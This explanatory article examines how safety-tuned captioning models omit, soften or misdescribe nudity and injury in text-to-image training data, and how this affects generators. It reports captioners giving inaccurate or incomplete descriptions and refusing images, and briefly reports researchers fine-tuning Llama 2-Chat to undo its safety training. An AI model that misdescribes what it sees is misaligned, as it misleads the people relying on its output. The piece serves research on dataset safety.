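# Sanitized captions on explicit or violent images in text-to-image training

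## How image generators learn from captions, and what a sanitized caption leaves out

Developers train text-to-image generators, which produce images from written descriptions, on large collections of images paired with captions. Many of the images come from the web, and until about 2023 most of the captions did too. Most captions now come from captioners, which are AI models that describe images. Developers run a captioner over a whole training set to replace or supplement the text found with the images, a practice known as recaptioning.

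Many captioners are safety-tuned, meaning their developers trained them to refuse or soften sexual, violent or otherwise sensitive output. Web collections contain explicit images (here, images showing nudity, sexual acts, gore or serious injury), and filters miss some of them. A safety-tuned captioner may give such an image a sanitized caption, one that leaves out, softens or misdescribes the explicit content. If the image stays in the training set, the generator learns from an explicit picture paired with a milder description. A developer might hope that prompts then can't produce the explicit content, since no word is linked to it. But the generator may learn to draw that content anyway, with no word that can be used to exclude it. Which outcome is more likely depends on how training uses captions.

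### The training step

Most leading generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the whole training loop in eight lines of pseudocode. The program picks an image and its caption. It draws random noise and mixes it into the image in a random proportion, anywhere from a light grain to near-total static. The generator receives the noisy image together with the caption and outputs a guess at the noise. The program then adjusts the generator's internal weights a little so as to shrink the squared error of the guess. With z for the noisy image, c for the caption, ε for the true noise and ε(z, c) for the guess, the error is

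‖ε(z, c) − ε‖²

and training consists of repeating this a very large number of times. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, describe an open generator that went through two million steps at its lowest resolution alone, with 512 images in each. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a bit at a time.

The i1 generator, like most recent ones, uses a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction between noise and image instead of the noise itself. The network uses the caption in the same way, and the difference doesn't affect anything below.

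A text encoder turns the caption into lists of numbers before it reaches the generator. Early systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Later ones used the language model T5, and many current ones use a large language model. The encoder has normally already been trained on a lot of other text, so it can still turn a word that is missing from the generator's training captions into numbers, which may be close to those for related words that do appear.

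### What the generator learns

Many pictures fit the caption "a dog on a lawn", and a very noisy image rarely shows which one the noise was added to. The guess with the smallest squared error is therefore an average over all the training images that fit both the noisy image and the caption. Removing the predicted noise moves a random starting point towards regions where training images with this caption are common. In this way the generator learns a distribution, written p(image | caption), which gives the probability of each possible image given the caption.

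Suppose that 30 of every 100 training images captioned "a dog on a lawn" show a leash, and that no caption ever mentions one. A perfectly trained generator would then draw a leash in about 30% of its pictures for that prompt. Real generators only approximate this, and they pool what they learn across similar captions, so their actual rate may differ. The leash is an unnamed concept, something visible in the training images that their captions do not mention. The user has no text control over it, meaning that no wording reliably brings it in or keeps it out.

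If the captioner writes "on a leash" wherever it applies, images of leashed dogs no longer share a caption with other dog images, and a prompt that doesn't mention a leash yields mostly dogs without leashes. An accurate caption supplies a word for the content and keeps the model from associating that content with captions that lack the word.

Changing only the captions can change what a generator draws. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) continued training an early Stable Diffusion model on the same million images, in the same order, with different sets of captions. They report that the distribution of key terms in the captions strongly influenced the resulting model's bias, for instance in the gender of the people it drew. They had removed potentially explicit images beforehand, so the finding applies to nudity only by analogy.

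### Blanked captions and guidance

In a small share of training steps, the program replaces the caption with an empty string. Brack and colleagues did this for 10% of samples. On those steps the generator has to predict the noise without a description, so it learns p(image), the distribution of the training set as a whole. Because the caption is missing, a nude photograph contributes the same to these steps whether its original caption was accurate or bland.

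Developers blank captions because it gives them two predictions from one network, and a sampling method called guidance combines the two. In the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses, with ∅ for the empty caption and w for the strength of guidance:

guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + w × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

The guided prediction is the prediction without a prompt plus w times the difference the prompt makes. As the survey *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, w = 0 ignores the prompt, w = 1 gives the plain prompted prediction, and anything above 1 pushes further towards the prompt and away from what the model draws without one. (In Ho and Salimans's numbering, 0 is the 1 used here.) If the prediction at some point in the image is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, w = 12 turns it into 0.2 + 12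 × 0.1 = 1.4. Zeng and colleagues chose 12 for i1, and they list defaults between 4 and 7 for several other generators.

Guidance acts differently on named and unnamed content, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of p(image | caption) to p(image) is proportional to p(caption | image), the probability that a given image would carry a given caption. Exaggerating the difference between the two predictions amounts, roughly, to sampling from

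p(image | caption) × p(caption | image)^(w − 1)

which favours images for which the prompt is a likely caption. If the captioner writes "a dog on a lawn" whether or not there is a leash, the second factor is the same for both kinds of image, and guidance has no grip on the leash. If the captioner is accurate, a leashed dog seldom carries the plain caption, and guidance pushes leashes away from the plain prompt. The argument assumes perfect predictions. Ho and Salimans themselves caution that the difference between two learned predictions is not in general the gradient of any classifier. Still, it gives a reason to expect that accurate captions recruit guidance as a kind of filter and that bland ones forgo it. How often explicit content would then turn up on an innocent prompt, one that neither asks for it nor hints at it, depends on how many explicit images share that prompt's kind of caption.

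### Why models now write the captions

Recaptioning became common practice after OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues argued that generators followed prompts badly because they were trained on poor web captions. People who write captions name the main subject but leave out background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen, and the number, positions and colours of objects. Often the text attached to a web image doesn't describe it at all. In one of the paper's examples, the text attached to a photograph of a bathtub advertised a plumbing retailer, while OpenAI's captioner generated a paragraph about the tub, the wooden wall behind it and the three lamps above.

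Researchers tested the effect of captions by training identical generators on the same images with web captions, with 95% short synthetic captions, or with 95% long ones. On an automated measure of how well image and text match, both generators trained mostly on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the web-caption generator when the test used web captions, and markedly higher when it used long descriptive ones. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) offers two explanations for gains of this kind: the new captions resemble the prompts people type, and they carry more information per image.

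DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% synthetic and 5% original captions. Betker and colleagues kept some human text because a captioner's output can have regularities, such as in punctuation, caption length or opening words, that are hard to detect and become biases in the generator. Never mentioning nudity is the same kind of regularity, with larger consequences.

By 2025, Brack and colleagues called synthetic captions the de facto standard. For the i1 recipe, Zeng and colleagues cropped each image to a square, shrank it if necessary, and gave it to the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with the instruction, "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." Each image received between one and five captions. The model generated all of them except one set that came with a dataset of AI-generated pictures, though for two text-heavy datasets the instruction also included the wording or annotation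 already on file. The human-written 5% is therefore gone, and if the model leaves something out of its captions, there is usually no other text that might mention it.

They also trained generators on the same images with captions from five different models, and the choice of captioner substantially affected benchmark scores. A generator trained only on long captions scored just 0.17 on one benchmark when given short prompts, but 0.73 when a language model first expanded the prompts into paragraphs. Many users' prompts therefore pass through another model before they reach the generator. If that model is also safety-tuned, it can soften a prompt much as a captioner softens a caption.

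Some pipelines try to remove explicit images before they reach the captioner. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built an open dataset of 104 million images and ran their safety filters before captioning. They dropped an image if any one of three classifiers flagged it. This removed 1.19 million images, in addition to 1.29 million that an earlier safety revision of one source had excluded. A manual check of the nearest neighbours of known explicit images found no other explicit images, but they caution that no filtering pipeline can guarantee perfect coverage.

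Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) released captions for about 490 million images exactly as the captioner produced them, leaving safety filtering to each training pipeline (*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*). Zeng and colleagues list data filtering among the design choices they did not study.

### One image, four captions

If a non-graphic photograph of a nude adult lying on a bed beside a window has slipped through the filters, a captioner can respond in four ways.

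| Response | Invented caption |
|---|---|
| Names the nudity | A nude man lies on an unmade bed beside a window, in soft morning light. |
| Omits it | A man lies on an unmade bed beside a window, in soft morning light. |
| Softens or misdescribes it | An intimate, artistic study of a man at rest. *Or:* A man in a beige bodysuit lies on an unmade bed. |
| Refuses | I can't describe this image. |

When a caption names the nudity in an image, the training pipeline can keep the pair, and the generator learns a word for what the picture shows. The pipeline can also delete the image because of that word, or delete only the caption. *Imagen 3* (2024), the report on a Google generator, describes a process that first removes unsafe images, then pairs each remaining image with original captions and synthetic ones from several models, and finally filters out unsafe captions. If our photograph had survived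 the image filter, a caption filter of that sort could remove the one accurate caption and keep the vaguer ones. Accurate wording can also be lost because text encoders cut off long inputs. Over 99.8% of the captions that Oh and colleagues released exceed the 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) that CLIP accepts, and any words after the cutoff never reach the generator.

When a captioner omits the nudity in an image, a text filter can't detect it from the caption, and the image stays in the training data. Safety tuning is one possible cause of the omission, and filtered training data is another. *CapRL* (2025) describes a captioner for which violence and pornography were filtered out of the collected images, and a model trained this way may have few words for such content. The generator receives the same image and caption whatever the cause.

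A softened caption can be vague or false, and the two affect the generator differently. "An intimate, artistic study" is vague but true. If the captioner uses that phrase for nudes and seldom for anything else, the generator learns it as a term for nudity. Text can then still control nudity, but an ordinary user might type the phrase without intending to request it. Describing a nude person as wearing a beige bodysuit is false. That caption associates nudity with a kind of clothing, so a later request for a beige bodysuit samples from a distribution that includes nude bodies.

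A refusal is easier for a pipeline to detect than a sanitized caption. Commercial captioning services sometimes refuse an image before the model writes anything. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which describes a captioned dataset, notes that the service it used blocks images and responses for certain core harms such as child safety, a much narrower class than adult nudity. After a refusal, the pipeline may drop the image, try a different captioner, or fall back on the original web text, which can be franker than anything a model would write. It may also train on the image with a blank caption, so that the image affects only what the generator learns to produce without a prompt. A careless pipeline could even store the refusal as the caption, and explicit images from all over the dataset would then share a sentence such as "I can't describe this image."

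Captions that omit or soften explicit or violent content matter most because the image stays in the training data, the caption looks normal, and the pipeline doesn't flag a problem.

### Missing details and false ones

Researchers who study captions borrow two terms from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the image's contents that appear in the caption, and precision is the share of the caption's details that appear in the image. Omitting nudity from a caption lowers recall but can leave precision perfect. Describing a nude person as wearing a beige bodysuit lowers both, because the caption omits the nudity and adds clothing that isn't in the image.

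Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, varied caption precision and recall separately, using about 8,000 images with human-written captions. They raised recall by adding up to three descriptions of particular regions of the image. They lowered precision by having a language model introduce a few errors into a set proportion of the sentences, leaving most of each sentence correct. They then fine-tuned a generator on each version and measured how well it handled colours, shapes, textures and relations between objects.

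| Captions used for training | No regional descriptions | Three regional descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence altered | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| Every sentence correct | 0.320 | 0.347 |

Generators trained on short, correct captions did better than those trained on long captions with errors, and extra detail helped less once the captions were correct. A second experiment, which compared three captioners, had a similar result. The captioner that wrote tersely and precisely produced a slightly better generator than the one that mentioned three times as many things but made more mistakes.

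Cheng and colleagues scored whether the generator drew what the prompt asked for, but not what else appeared in the picture. Their result therefore doesn't show that omission is harmless, because the problem with an unnamed concept is that it can appear when the prompt didn't ask for it. The result does suggest that a captioner that invents clothing does more to distort what the generator learns about the caption's words than one that leaves the nudity out.

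DALL-E 3's training captions had both faults in a harmless domain. Betker and colleagues report that the captioner either invented a species or did not mention one when describing birds and botanical drawings, and that the finished generator was unreliable at drawing particular species on request. The generator was also unreliable at placing objects to the left of or underneath one another, which the captioner had described poorly. The developers attribute these weaknesses to the captions. They ran no comparison to test this, but it fits the account of training above.

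Quality checks on captions tend to look for false statements. Oh and colleagues split each caption into single claims and use a second model to check each claim against the image. They describe an unsupported claim as giving the generator "an inconsistent training pair". Their own captions contain about 15 claims in the first 64 words, so in a similar caption the false mention of a bodysuit would be one failed claim in fifteen. The caption that leaves out the nudity would score perfectly. They acknowledge that the audit scores only the claims in a caption, and that finding omissions requires an inventory that starts from the image.

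## Protection, hazard or minor detail: the main views

A sanitized caption can pass the usual quality checks, so the case for worrying about it rests on its effect on the generator. There are four main positions: sanitized captions protect people, they create a hazard, they hardly matter, or developers would do better to delete the explicit images than to worry about the wording. Hardly anyone has argued for any of these in print, so the numbered arguments are reconstructions. Italics mark the premise that most needs evidence.

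### Protection

1. A generator draws something on request only if training has linked the words of the request to it.
2. If no caption of a nude image mentions nudity, training never makes that link.
3. *A user who asks for nudity, in whatever words, therefore doesn't get it.*
4. The nude images still teach the generator how bodies are built, which helps it draw clothed people.
5. Sanitized captions therefore block deliberate misuse while keeping what is useful in the images.

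No published source appears to defend sanitized captions as a deliberate training policy. The nearest support is in research on captioners, where *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a safety gain when a captioner produces fewer explicit descriptions of explicit photographs. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to what generators learn. A bland caption can spare a reader explicit detail if they never see the photograph, but a generator in training receives the photograph too, and the training program scores its guesses against it.

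"In whatever words" is a hard standard to meet. The text encoder may place the word "nude" near phrases that do occur in the captions, such as "bare shoulders" or "a life-drawing class". Users may also discover that some bland phrase often produces nudes and share it as a code. If the developer releases the generator's weights, anyone can fine-tune it on a small set of explicitly captioned images to link the missing word to something it can already draw.

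Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran an experiment that bears on this premise, although they designed it to measure the effect of unsafe training images. They trained generators on 7.94 million images, of which a classifier labelled 1.2% unsafe. The classifier's categories include nudity, sexual content and violence, but also weapons and disasters. One generator used ordinary CLIP as its text encoder, and another used Safe-CLIP, a version retrained to treat unsafe descriptions like safe ones. Safe-CLIP should make a frank caption reach the generator as something closer to a bland one, so comparing the two generators roughly approximates the effect of sanitizing captions.

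They then gave each generator 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe pictures. The CLIP version produced unsafe pictures 18.5% of the time and the Safe-CLIP version 13.0%, so weakening the link between words and content helped but didn't solve the problem. When they also deleted the unsafe training images, the Safe-CLIP figure fell to 9.6%, which suggests that the generator had been learning from those images even though the encoder had toned down their captions. The encoder also tones down the test prompts, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect on training.

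### Hazard

1. Training scores the generator on the image, so it learns to draw what the images show whether or not the captions mention it.
2. The bland words that accompany explicit images become their label.
3. *Ordinary prompts that use those words then produce explicit pictures often enough to matter.*
4. Because no word stands for the content, nobody can ask for it or exclude it by name.
5. Sanitized captions therefore expose people who never wanted explicit content, and they weaken any safeguard that works through words.

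The italicized premise concerns leakage, meaning explicit content in images generated from innocent prompts. The protection argument is about users who request explicit content, while the hazard argument is about users who request something innocent, such as a man resting on a bed, and get a nude. Both arguments could be right about the same generator, since it might respond poorly to the word "nude" and also produce nudes that nobody requested.

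The hobbyist developer of bigASP, a series of open image generators, has described much the same mechanism in a milder setting. The developer trains the generators partly on lists of tags, randomly dropping some so that the generator learns to fill in what a short prompt leaves out. Version 2.5 added too many things the prompt hadn't mentioned. In *bigASP 3.0 Progress Update (and 2.6)*, the developer blames dropping every tag equally often, and gives headstands as an example. A generator trained on many images of headstands without the tag can produce one when asked for a portrait, which few users would want.

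If the program always drops the headstand tag, the headstand is like the leash that no caption mentions. Dropping the tag some of the time has a smaller effect. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 training portraits show a headstand. If the program drops the tag half the time, about 5 of the 995 portraits without the tag show a headstand, and a well-trained generator draws one in about 0.5% of plain portraits. If the program always drops the tag, the figure is 1%.

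The developer's remedy was to drop common tags often and rare ones seldom, so that unusual things appear mainly on request. The developer drops even the rarest tags 10% of the time, to keep the generator from depending on them too rigidly. A safety-tuned captioner can do the reverse, because the words it leaves out may describe something rare that few users want to see unless they ask for it. The account of version 2.5 is one developer's belief about tags in general, and no controlled comparison supports it.

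### A separate complaint about quality

The same person also built JoyCaption, a captioner for people who train diffusion models, and wrote about both projects in *JoyCaption: The VQA Hellscape*. The Beta One version has about 119,000 downloads on the developer's account, fancyfeast, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the model card, also copied at Hugging Face's *llama-joycaption-beta-one-hf-llava*, the developer describes JoyCaption as free, open and uncensored, mocks evasive captions ("No 'cylindrical shaped object with a white substance coming out on it' here"), and promises equal coverage of material that is and isn't safe for work.

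The developer's stated reason for building it was that hobbyists who wanted automatic captions had to use either ChatGPT, which was expensive and "heavily censored", or open captioners that performed terribly on sexual material. The article also includes complaints about commercial models that return scolding messages because a photograph contains a face, and about one that flagged roughly a tenth of the developer's landscape photographs. These refusals and warnings at least show the user that something has gone wrong, whereas an evasive caption does not.

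JoyCaption's model card implies rather than argues that evasive captions make training worse. Detailed captions improve generators, and a captioner that is vague about sex can't provide that improvement for sexual images. The card makes no claim about leakage. People worried about leakage would also ask for accurate captions, but for nearly the opposite reason. JoyCaption's developer wants users to be able to generate sexual content, while those worried about leakage want it named so that people can keep it out. Defenders of the protection view might even welcome the complaint about quality, because a generator that draws nudity badly on request is close to what they want.

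There is some evidence that inaccurate captions harm training, but it mostly concerns false details, as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues also found that a generator did better when the captioner was given the same cropped image as the generator. A captioner given the full image may describe objects that were cropped out.

JoyCaption can also write sanitized captions on request. The instructions for an earlier version, which svjack republished in *JoyCaption*, include the optional line "Do NOT include anything sexual; keep it PG." Another option makes the captioner state whether an image is safe for work, suggestive or not safe for work. A trainer who used both might get a sanitized description with a clear safety label, which could restore some control through prompts even if the description never mentions a body part.

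Accurate captions don't have to be lewd. In *Any chance of getting at least a generalist approximation of the prompt*, slightlyoutofphase asked for the captioning instructions behind bigASP 3. A prompt posted in that discussion includes an instruction to describe visible adult nudity or sexual content "plainly and neutrally" when it matters for recreating the image.

### Minor detail

1. Explicit images make up a small share of the training set, and filters make it smaller.
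2. They are spread over many kinds of caption, so they contribute very little to what the generator draws for any one prompt.
3. Services also check prompts and finished pictures, and a classifier that looks at a finished picture doesn't depend on the training captions.
4. *Rewording the captions of those few images therefore makes no noticeable difference to what users see.*

In the training set that Friedrich and colleagues used, the classifier labelled 96,000 images unsafe, and 27.9% of those fell under nudity. That is about 27,000 images, or one in 300 of the whole set.

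The best evidence for this view is Friedrich and colleagues' results for safe prompts. They trained seven versions of the generator with contamination rates from 0% to 9.6% and gave each version 1,000 safe prompts. Each produced between 5 and 15 pictures that the classifier flagged as unsafe, and the number did not tend to rise with contamination. The two versions trained at 9.6% had the fewest and the most. Friedrich and colleagues treat the rate of about 1% as classifier noise and conclude that contamination is invisible to ordinary users.

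But the researchers didn't vary how frankly the captions described the unsafe images, so the result's meaning depends on what those captions said. If they named the content, accurate captioning would explain the low rate of unsafe outputs on safe prompts, and the result wouldn't undermine the hazard argument. If they were bland, the result is strong evidence against that argument. The training images were AI-generated and came from three collections with different captions. Google's Gemini captioned one of the collections. Someone would have to read the captions of the flagged images to find out how frank they were.

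A small leak would also have been hard to detect. With 1,000 prompts per generator and a rate near 1%, two versions have to differ by almost a full percentage point before chance is an unlikely explanation. A leak a tenth of that size would still put explicit content into about 10,000 pictures a day on a service that makes ten million.

The claim that explicit images are thinly spread looks doubtful too. Nudes probably cluster around beds, baths, beaches and artists' studios, and serious injuries around crashes and battlefields. A generator might almost never produce an unrequested nude when asked for a dog, but do so fairly often when asked for a person in a bath. An average over all prompts would hide that difference.

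Even a small share of contaminated training data can noticeably increase unsafe output. A contamination rate of 1.2% raised the share of unsafe pictures generated from prompts for unsafe content from 18.3% to 22.8%. Other safeguards help only while they are in place, and Friedrich and colleagues point out that people who download an open generator can remove the ones that operate when it makes a picture.

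### Deletion

1. A generator can't learn from an image that it never receives.
2. *Filters can find nearly all the explicit images, and the generator loses little of value without them.*
3. After that, it doesn't matter how a captioner would have described them.

If the italicized premise holds, developers no longer need to debate captions. Friedrich and colleagues removed every image the classifier had flagged and found no measurable loss on three automated scores of picture quality and fit to the prompt. None of those scores measures anatomy separately, so the result only partly addresses the protection argument's claim that nude images help a generator draw clothed people.

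It is harder to establish whether filters find nearly all the explicit images. Friedrich and colleagues took 1.5 million web photographs from MONET, an open dataset whose builders had already applied three safety classifiers. None of these photographs scored above 0.5 on MONET's own measures of unsafe content, but 6.1% were flagged by at least one of four other classifiers. Many of those flags may concern weapons or other material outside MONET's definition, and some are surely mistakes. Even so, a developer who deletes only what one filter catches may keep images that another would classify as explicit, and a captioner will still have to describe them.

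The generator trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the full set of mostly adversarial prompts. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that it does this by combining things it learned from harmless images. If so, deleting explicit images can make their captions irrelevant without making the generator safe.

### Where the views divide

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

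- **How common is sanitizing?** If captioners nearly always name nudity and injury when they see them, the protection and hazard arguments both describe something that seldom happens. A captioner might also be frank about nudity and coy about gore, or the reverse.
- **Does a generator learn what its captions never name?** The hazard argument needs it to. So does the protection argument, which expects nude images to teach anatomy without a word for nudity. Its defenders must then explain why the generator would learn the parts of a body from these images but not learn to draw the whole nude.
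- **Does the unnamed content leak?** A generator might be able to draw something and still almost never do so on an innocent prompt. The rate needs measuring separately for prompts that resemble the sanitized captions, since that is where the hazard argument predicts trouble.
- **Which safeguards depend on names?** A filter that searches captions needs the word, while a classifier that examines the picture doesn't. The more a developer relies on words, the more a missing word costs.
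- **What do the alternatives cost?** Accurate captions may make explicit content easier to request. Deletion may remove medical, artistic or news images that a generator could use, and Yousaf and colleagues consider filtering computationally infeasible for collections of billions of images. A developer who recaptions such a collection already runs a vision-language model over every image, however, so a safety check of similar size would add to a bill that the developer has chosen to pay.

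## How often captioners leave nudity and injury out

Some of the clearest figures on how often captioners sanitize come from two research teams that tried to make a captioner less explicit. Both teams counted explicit captions before and after the change to show that it had worked, and the "before" counts are as informative here as the "after" counts.

### Retraining the image encoder

A typical captioner consists mainly of an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which turns those numbers into sentences. Both teams worked with LLaVA, an open model whose encoder is the image half of CLIP. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained that half so that an explicit picture would produce roughly the same numbers as a harmless version of it.

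To get matched examples, the researchers put together 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences and used them to teach Llama 2-Chat, a safety-tuned language model, to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones. This was enough to undo its safety training. They ran the altered model on captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and had an image generator illustrate the results. This produced 165,000 sets, each with a harmless photograph, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe picture. The unsafe material covers twenty categories, including nudity, blood, brutality and theft.

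A frozen copy of the original encoder supplies the targets for retraining. With V for the encoder in training, V₀ for the frozen copy, v for a harmless photograph and v* for its unsafe counterpart, one part of the training error is

−cos(V(v*), V₀(v))

where cos, the cosine similarity, measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The error is smallest when the unsafe picture gives the same direction as the harmless photograph gave originally. A second part pulls the unsafe picture towards the harmless caption, and others keep the encoder from changing what it does with harmless pictures. Poppi and colleagues then put the new encoder into LLaVA and left the language model alone. The language model receives numbers like those for a clothed person, so it describes a clothed person, or at least one whose clothing doesn't come up.

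Yousaf and colleagues noticed that many of these pairs matched badly. In one, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child had a caption about a cake as its harmless partner. They paired each unsafe caption with the harmless caption closest to it in meaning, which in this case described a child sitting at a table with food. They also added an error that grows when an unsafe picture remains closer to its unsafe caption, t*, than to the harmless one, t:

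log(1 + exp[cos(V(v*), T₀(t*)) − cos(V(v*), T₀(t))])

Here T₀ is the original text encoder. The aim was to make the model safer while preserving more of what it had learned. But a closer harmless match also makes a wrong caption harder to notice for anyone who later trains a generator on the captions. Under a picture of a gun, a caption about a child at a table doesn't look like a mistake the way a caption about cake does.

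### What LLaVA wrote before and after

Both teams tested LLaVA on real photographs from three sources. The first is part of the training data for NudeNet, a nudity detector. The second is a set of pornographic images from lists of web addresses. The third, the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), has pictures of harm, discrimination and unfairness. A language model then read each caption and judged whether it was unsafe. Yousaf and colleagues report these shares of unsafe captions:

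| Image encoder in LLaVA | NudeNet | Pornographic web images | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 56.4% | 24.2% |
| CLIP retrained on harmless pairs only | 66.8% | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Safe-CLIP | 31.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 25.4% | 27.6% | 7.7% |

With the SafeR-CLIP encoder, unsafe captions fell by about two-thirds on NudeNet and SMID and by half on the pornographic web images. Poppi and colleagues, who used 1,000 images from each source, had found that the share of unsafe captions fell from 62.6% to 26.7%, from 46.8% to 19.4% and from 22.2% to 11.7%. The two papers used different language models as judges, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but unsafe captions fell on all three sources in both. With LLaVA 1.6, a later version, the NudeNet figure fell from 66.4% to 10.0%.

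One before-and-after pair of captions from Yousaf and colleagues closely resembles the invented photograph of the man on the bed. With the original encoder, LLaVA describes a naked woman smiling and posing on a bed with a striped blanket. With the new encoder, it describes a woman lying on a bed with her head on a pillow, smiling and relaxed. In another pair, the first caption says that a man in a cowboy hat is exposing himself. The second leaves this out but adds a new detail, that the car behind him may be a Mercedes.

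The change would be hard to detect with ordinary tests. Yousaf and colleagues also had LLaVA caption everyday photographs and used three automatic scores to compare its captions with human ones. The scores fell from 15.9 to 14.6, from 26.1 to 25.2 and from 15.3 to 14.5. A developer choosing a captioner by scores like these would see that the model was slightly weaker, but not that it had stopped mentioning nudity.

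The lower rows of the table show what safety training can do to captions, but these encoders are research prototypes, and safety training may have affected the captioners in common use differently. The top row is better evidence of ordinary practice, because nobody had retrained that encoder for safety. About a quarter of its captions for the NudeNet photographs, and over two-fifths of those for the pornographic web images, still passed as safe.

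Those captions were not necessarily all sanitized, because the judge read each caption without seeing the picture. A safe verdict could mean that the photograph was mild, that LLaVA missed something, or that the caption mentioned nudity in words the judge rated safe. The unmodified LLaVA also had some safety tuning. In the main test by Poppi and colleagues, its language model was Llama 2-Chat, from the same safety-tuned family that they had to retrain before it would write unsafe captions.

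Captioners also differ widely before anyone modifies them. Yousaf and colleagues report a 19.6% rate of unsafe output on NudeNet for the unmodified LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model with a different encoder. If they scored both models the same way, LLaVA-OneVision was less explicit as released than the older LLaVA was after safety retraining.

For the comparison in the second row of the table, Yousaf and colleagues retrained CLIP on only the harmless photographs and captions and did nothing to steer it away from unsafe content. Unsafe captions still fell by 9 points on NudeNet and 7 on SMID. Fine-tuning a model on clean data for an unrelated purpose can apparently make its captions somewhat less frank.

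### Injury

SMID is the only one of the three sources that includes physical harm, but it only roughly indicates how captioners treat gore. The fall from 24.2% to 7.7% suggests that the retraining suppressed more than sexual content, as expected given that the training set had categories for blood and violence. The starting figure is much harder to interpret, because a truthful caption of some SMID images, such as those about discrimination, may contain nothing that a judge would call unsafe.

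Suppose that every unsafe caption belongs to a picture of physical harm. If 30% of the test pictures show such harm, LLaVA's captions included it for about four out of five of those pictures. If 80% do, the captions included it for fewer than one in three. The published percentage fits either case, and "physical harm" is a broader category than visible injury. Properly measuring how often captioners omit injuries would require photographs that people had already sorted by what the injury looks like, since a captioner might readily write "blood" but leave out a missing limb.

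### A test on one adult object

*ChastityBench v1.0*, a hobbyist benchmark, tests how vision-language models caption pictures of a chastity cage, a lockable sex toy worn over the penis. The test is narrow, but it distinguishes between refusing, naming the object, and giving an answer that avoids the name, which a single "safety" score would combine.

The benchmark reports "direct" and "indirect" mentions as shares of the answers a model gave, leaving refusals out. The indirect figure appears to include the direct mentions, because it is never the lower of the two and they often add up to more than 100%. On that reading, subtraction gives the share of answers that described the object without naming it:

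| Model | Answered | Named it | Described it without the name | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 99% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 28% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 10% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral Small | 99% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 5% | 95% | 1% | 4% |

*Only the first column is a share of all the pictures.*

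The benchmark's overall score multiplies candour by willingness to answer, so Mistral Small and Claude Opus 4.6 both finish near the bottom, although they would caption a training set very differently. Given 100 such pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 would refuse about 87, which a pipeline can detect, and would write about 12 captions that neither name nor describe the object. Mistral Small would write about 98 such captions, and GPT-5.4 about 41. Claude Opus 4.6, which has the strictest refusals, would therefore add the fewest sanitized captions to the data, provided that the pipeline dropped the refused images or sent them to a franker captioner such as JoyCaption.

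When a model describes the object without naming it, the benchmark's interpretation is that the model lacks the word because its developer scrubbed explicit terms from the training data. The model could also know the word but have learned to avoid it. GPT-5.4 named the object in 10% of answers at its default setting and in 5% at its highest reasoning setting, which is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. Kimi K2.5 named it more often with extended reasoning (75%) than without it (62%).

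Many people couldn't name this object either, so the results don't carry over to nudity, which every captioner has the words to describe. Newer models have also superseded the best-known ones in the table. The figures are still useful because developers seldom recaption a dataset when a better captioner appears, so an old model's captions can be used to train new generators for years.

### Captions in published datasets

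MONET, an open dataset of 104 million images, shows how such captions could spread. Aubin and colleagues captioned images with four models. They told ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL3-8B only to "Describe this image", asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the main objects, their relationships, the scene and the style, and ran Florence-2-Large in its built-in mode for detailed captions. They kept the instructions minimal to get each model's default behaviour, so if a model leaves out nudity or open wounds by default, its captions in the dataset will too.

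Using several captioners helps only if they leave out different things. One of the paper's sample images is a family photograph whose original web caption says that a baby is nursing while the father and brother look on. None of the four machine captions mentions nursing. Together they describe a newborn, a cloth, a striped shirt, soft lighting and a warm, intimate atmosphere, and one says the older brother is holding the baby. Breastfeeding isn't explicit content, and the models may have failed to recognize it, as other errors in the captions suggest.

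Few plainly explicit photographs should have reached these captioners, since three classifiers had screened the images first. Near its cutoff, one classifier mostly caught mild or harmless images, typically nudes in paintings and sculpture, so similar images probably remain just below that cutoff. Aubin and colleagues mention nudity but not blood or wounds when they describe the classifiers, so pictures of injuries may have passed more easily.

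Friedrich and colleagues used four outside classifiers, which together flagged 6.1% of 1.5 million MONET photographs. LlavaGuard, the one they relied on most, flagged 0.94%. ShieldGemma flagged 1.07%, Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker 1.18%, and LlamaGuard-3 3.38%.

The classifiers mostly flagged different photographs. Their four separate rates add up to 6.57%, slightly more than the combined 6.1%, so more than one classifier flagged the same photograph in fewer than one case in 200. The rates don't describe MONET as a whole, because Friedrich and colleagues took similar numbers of photographs from each of five main sources. LAION, a very large web collection, supplies about half of MONET's real photographs but only about a fifth of the sample.

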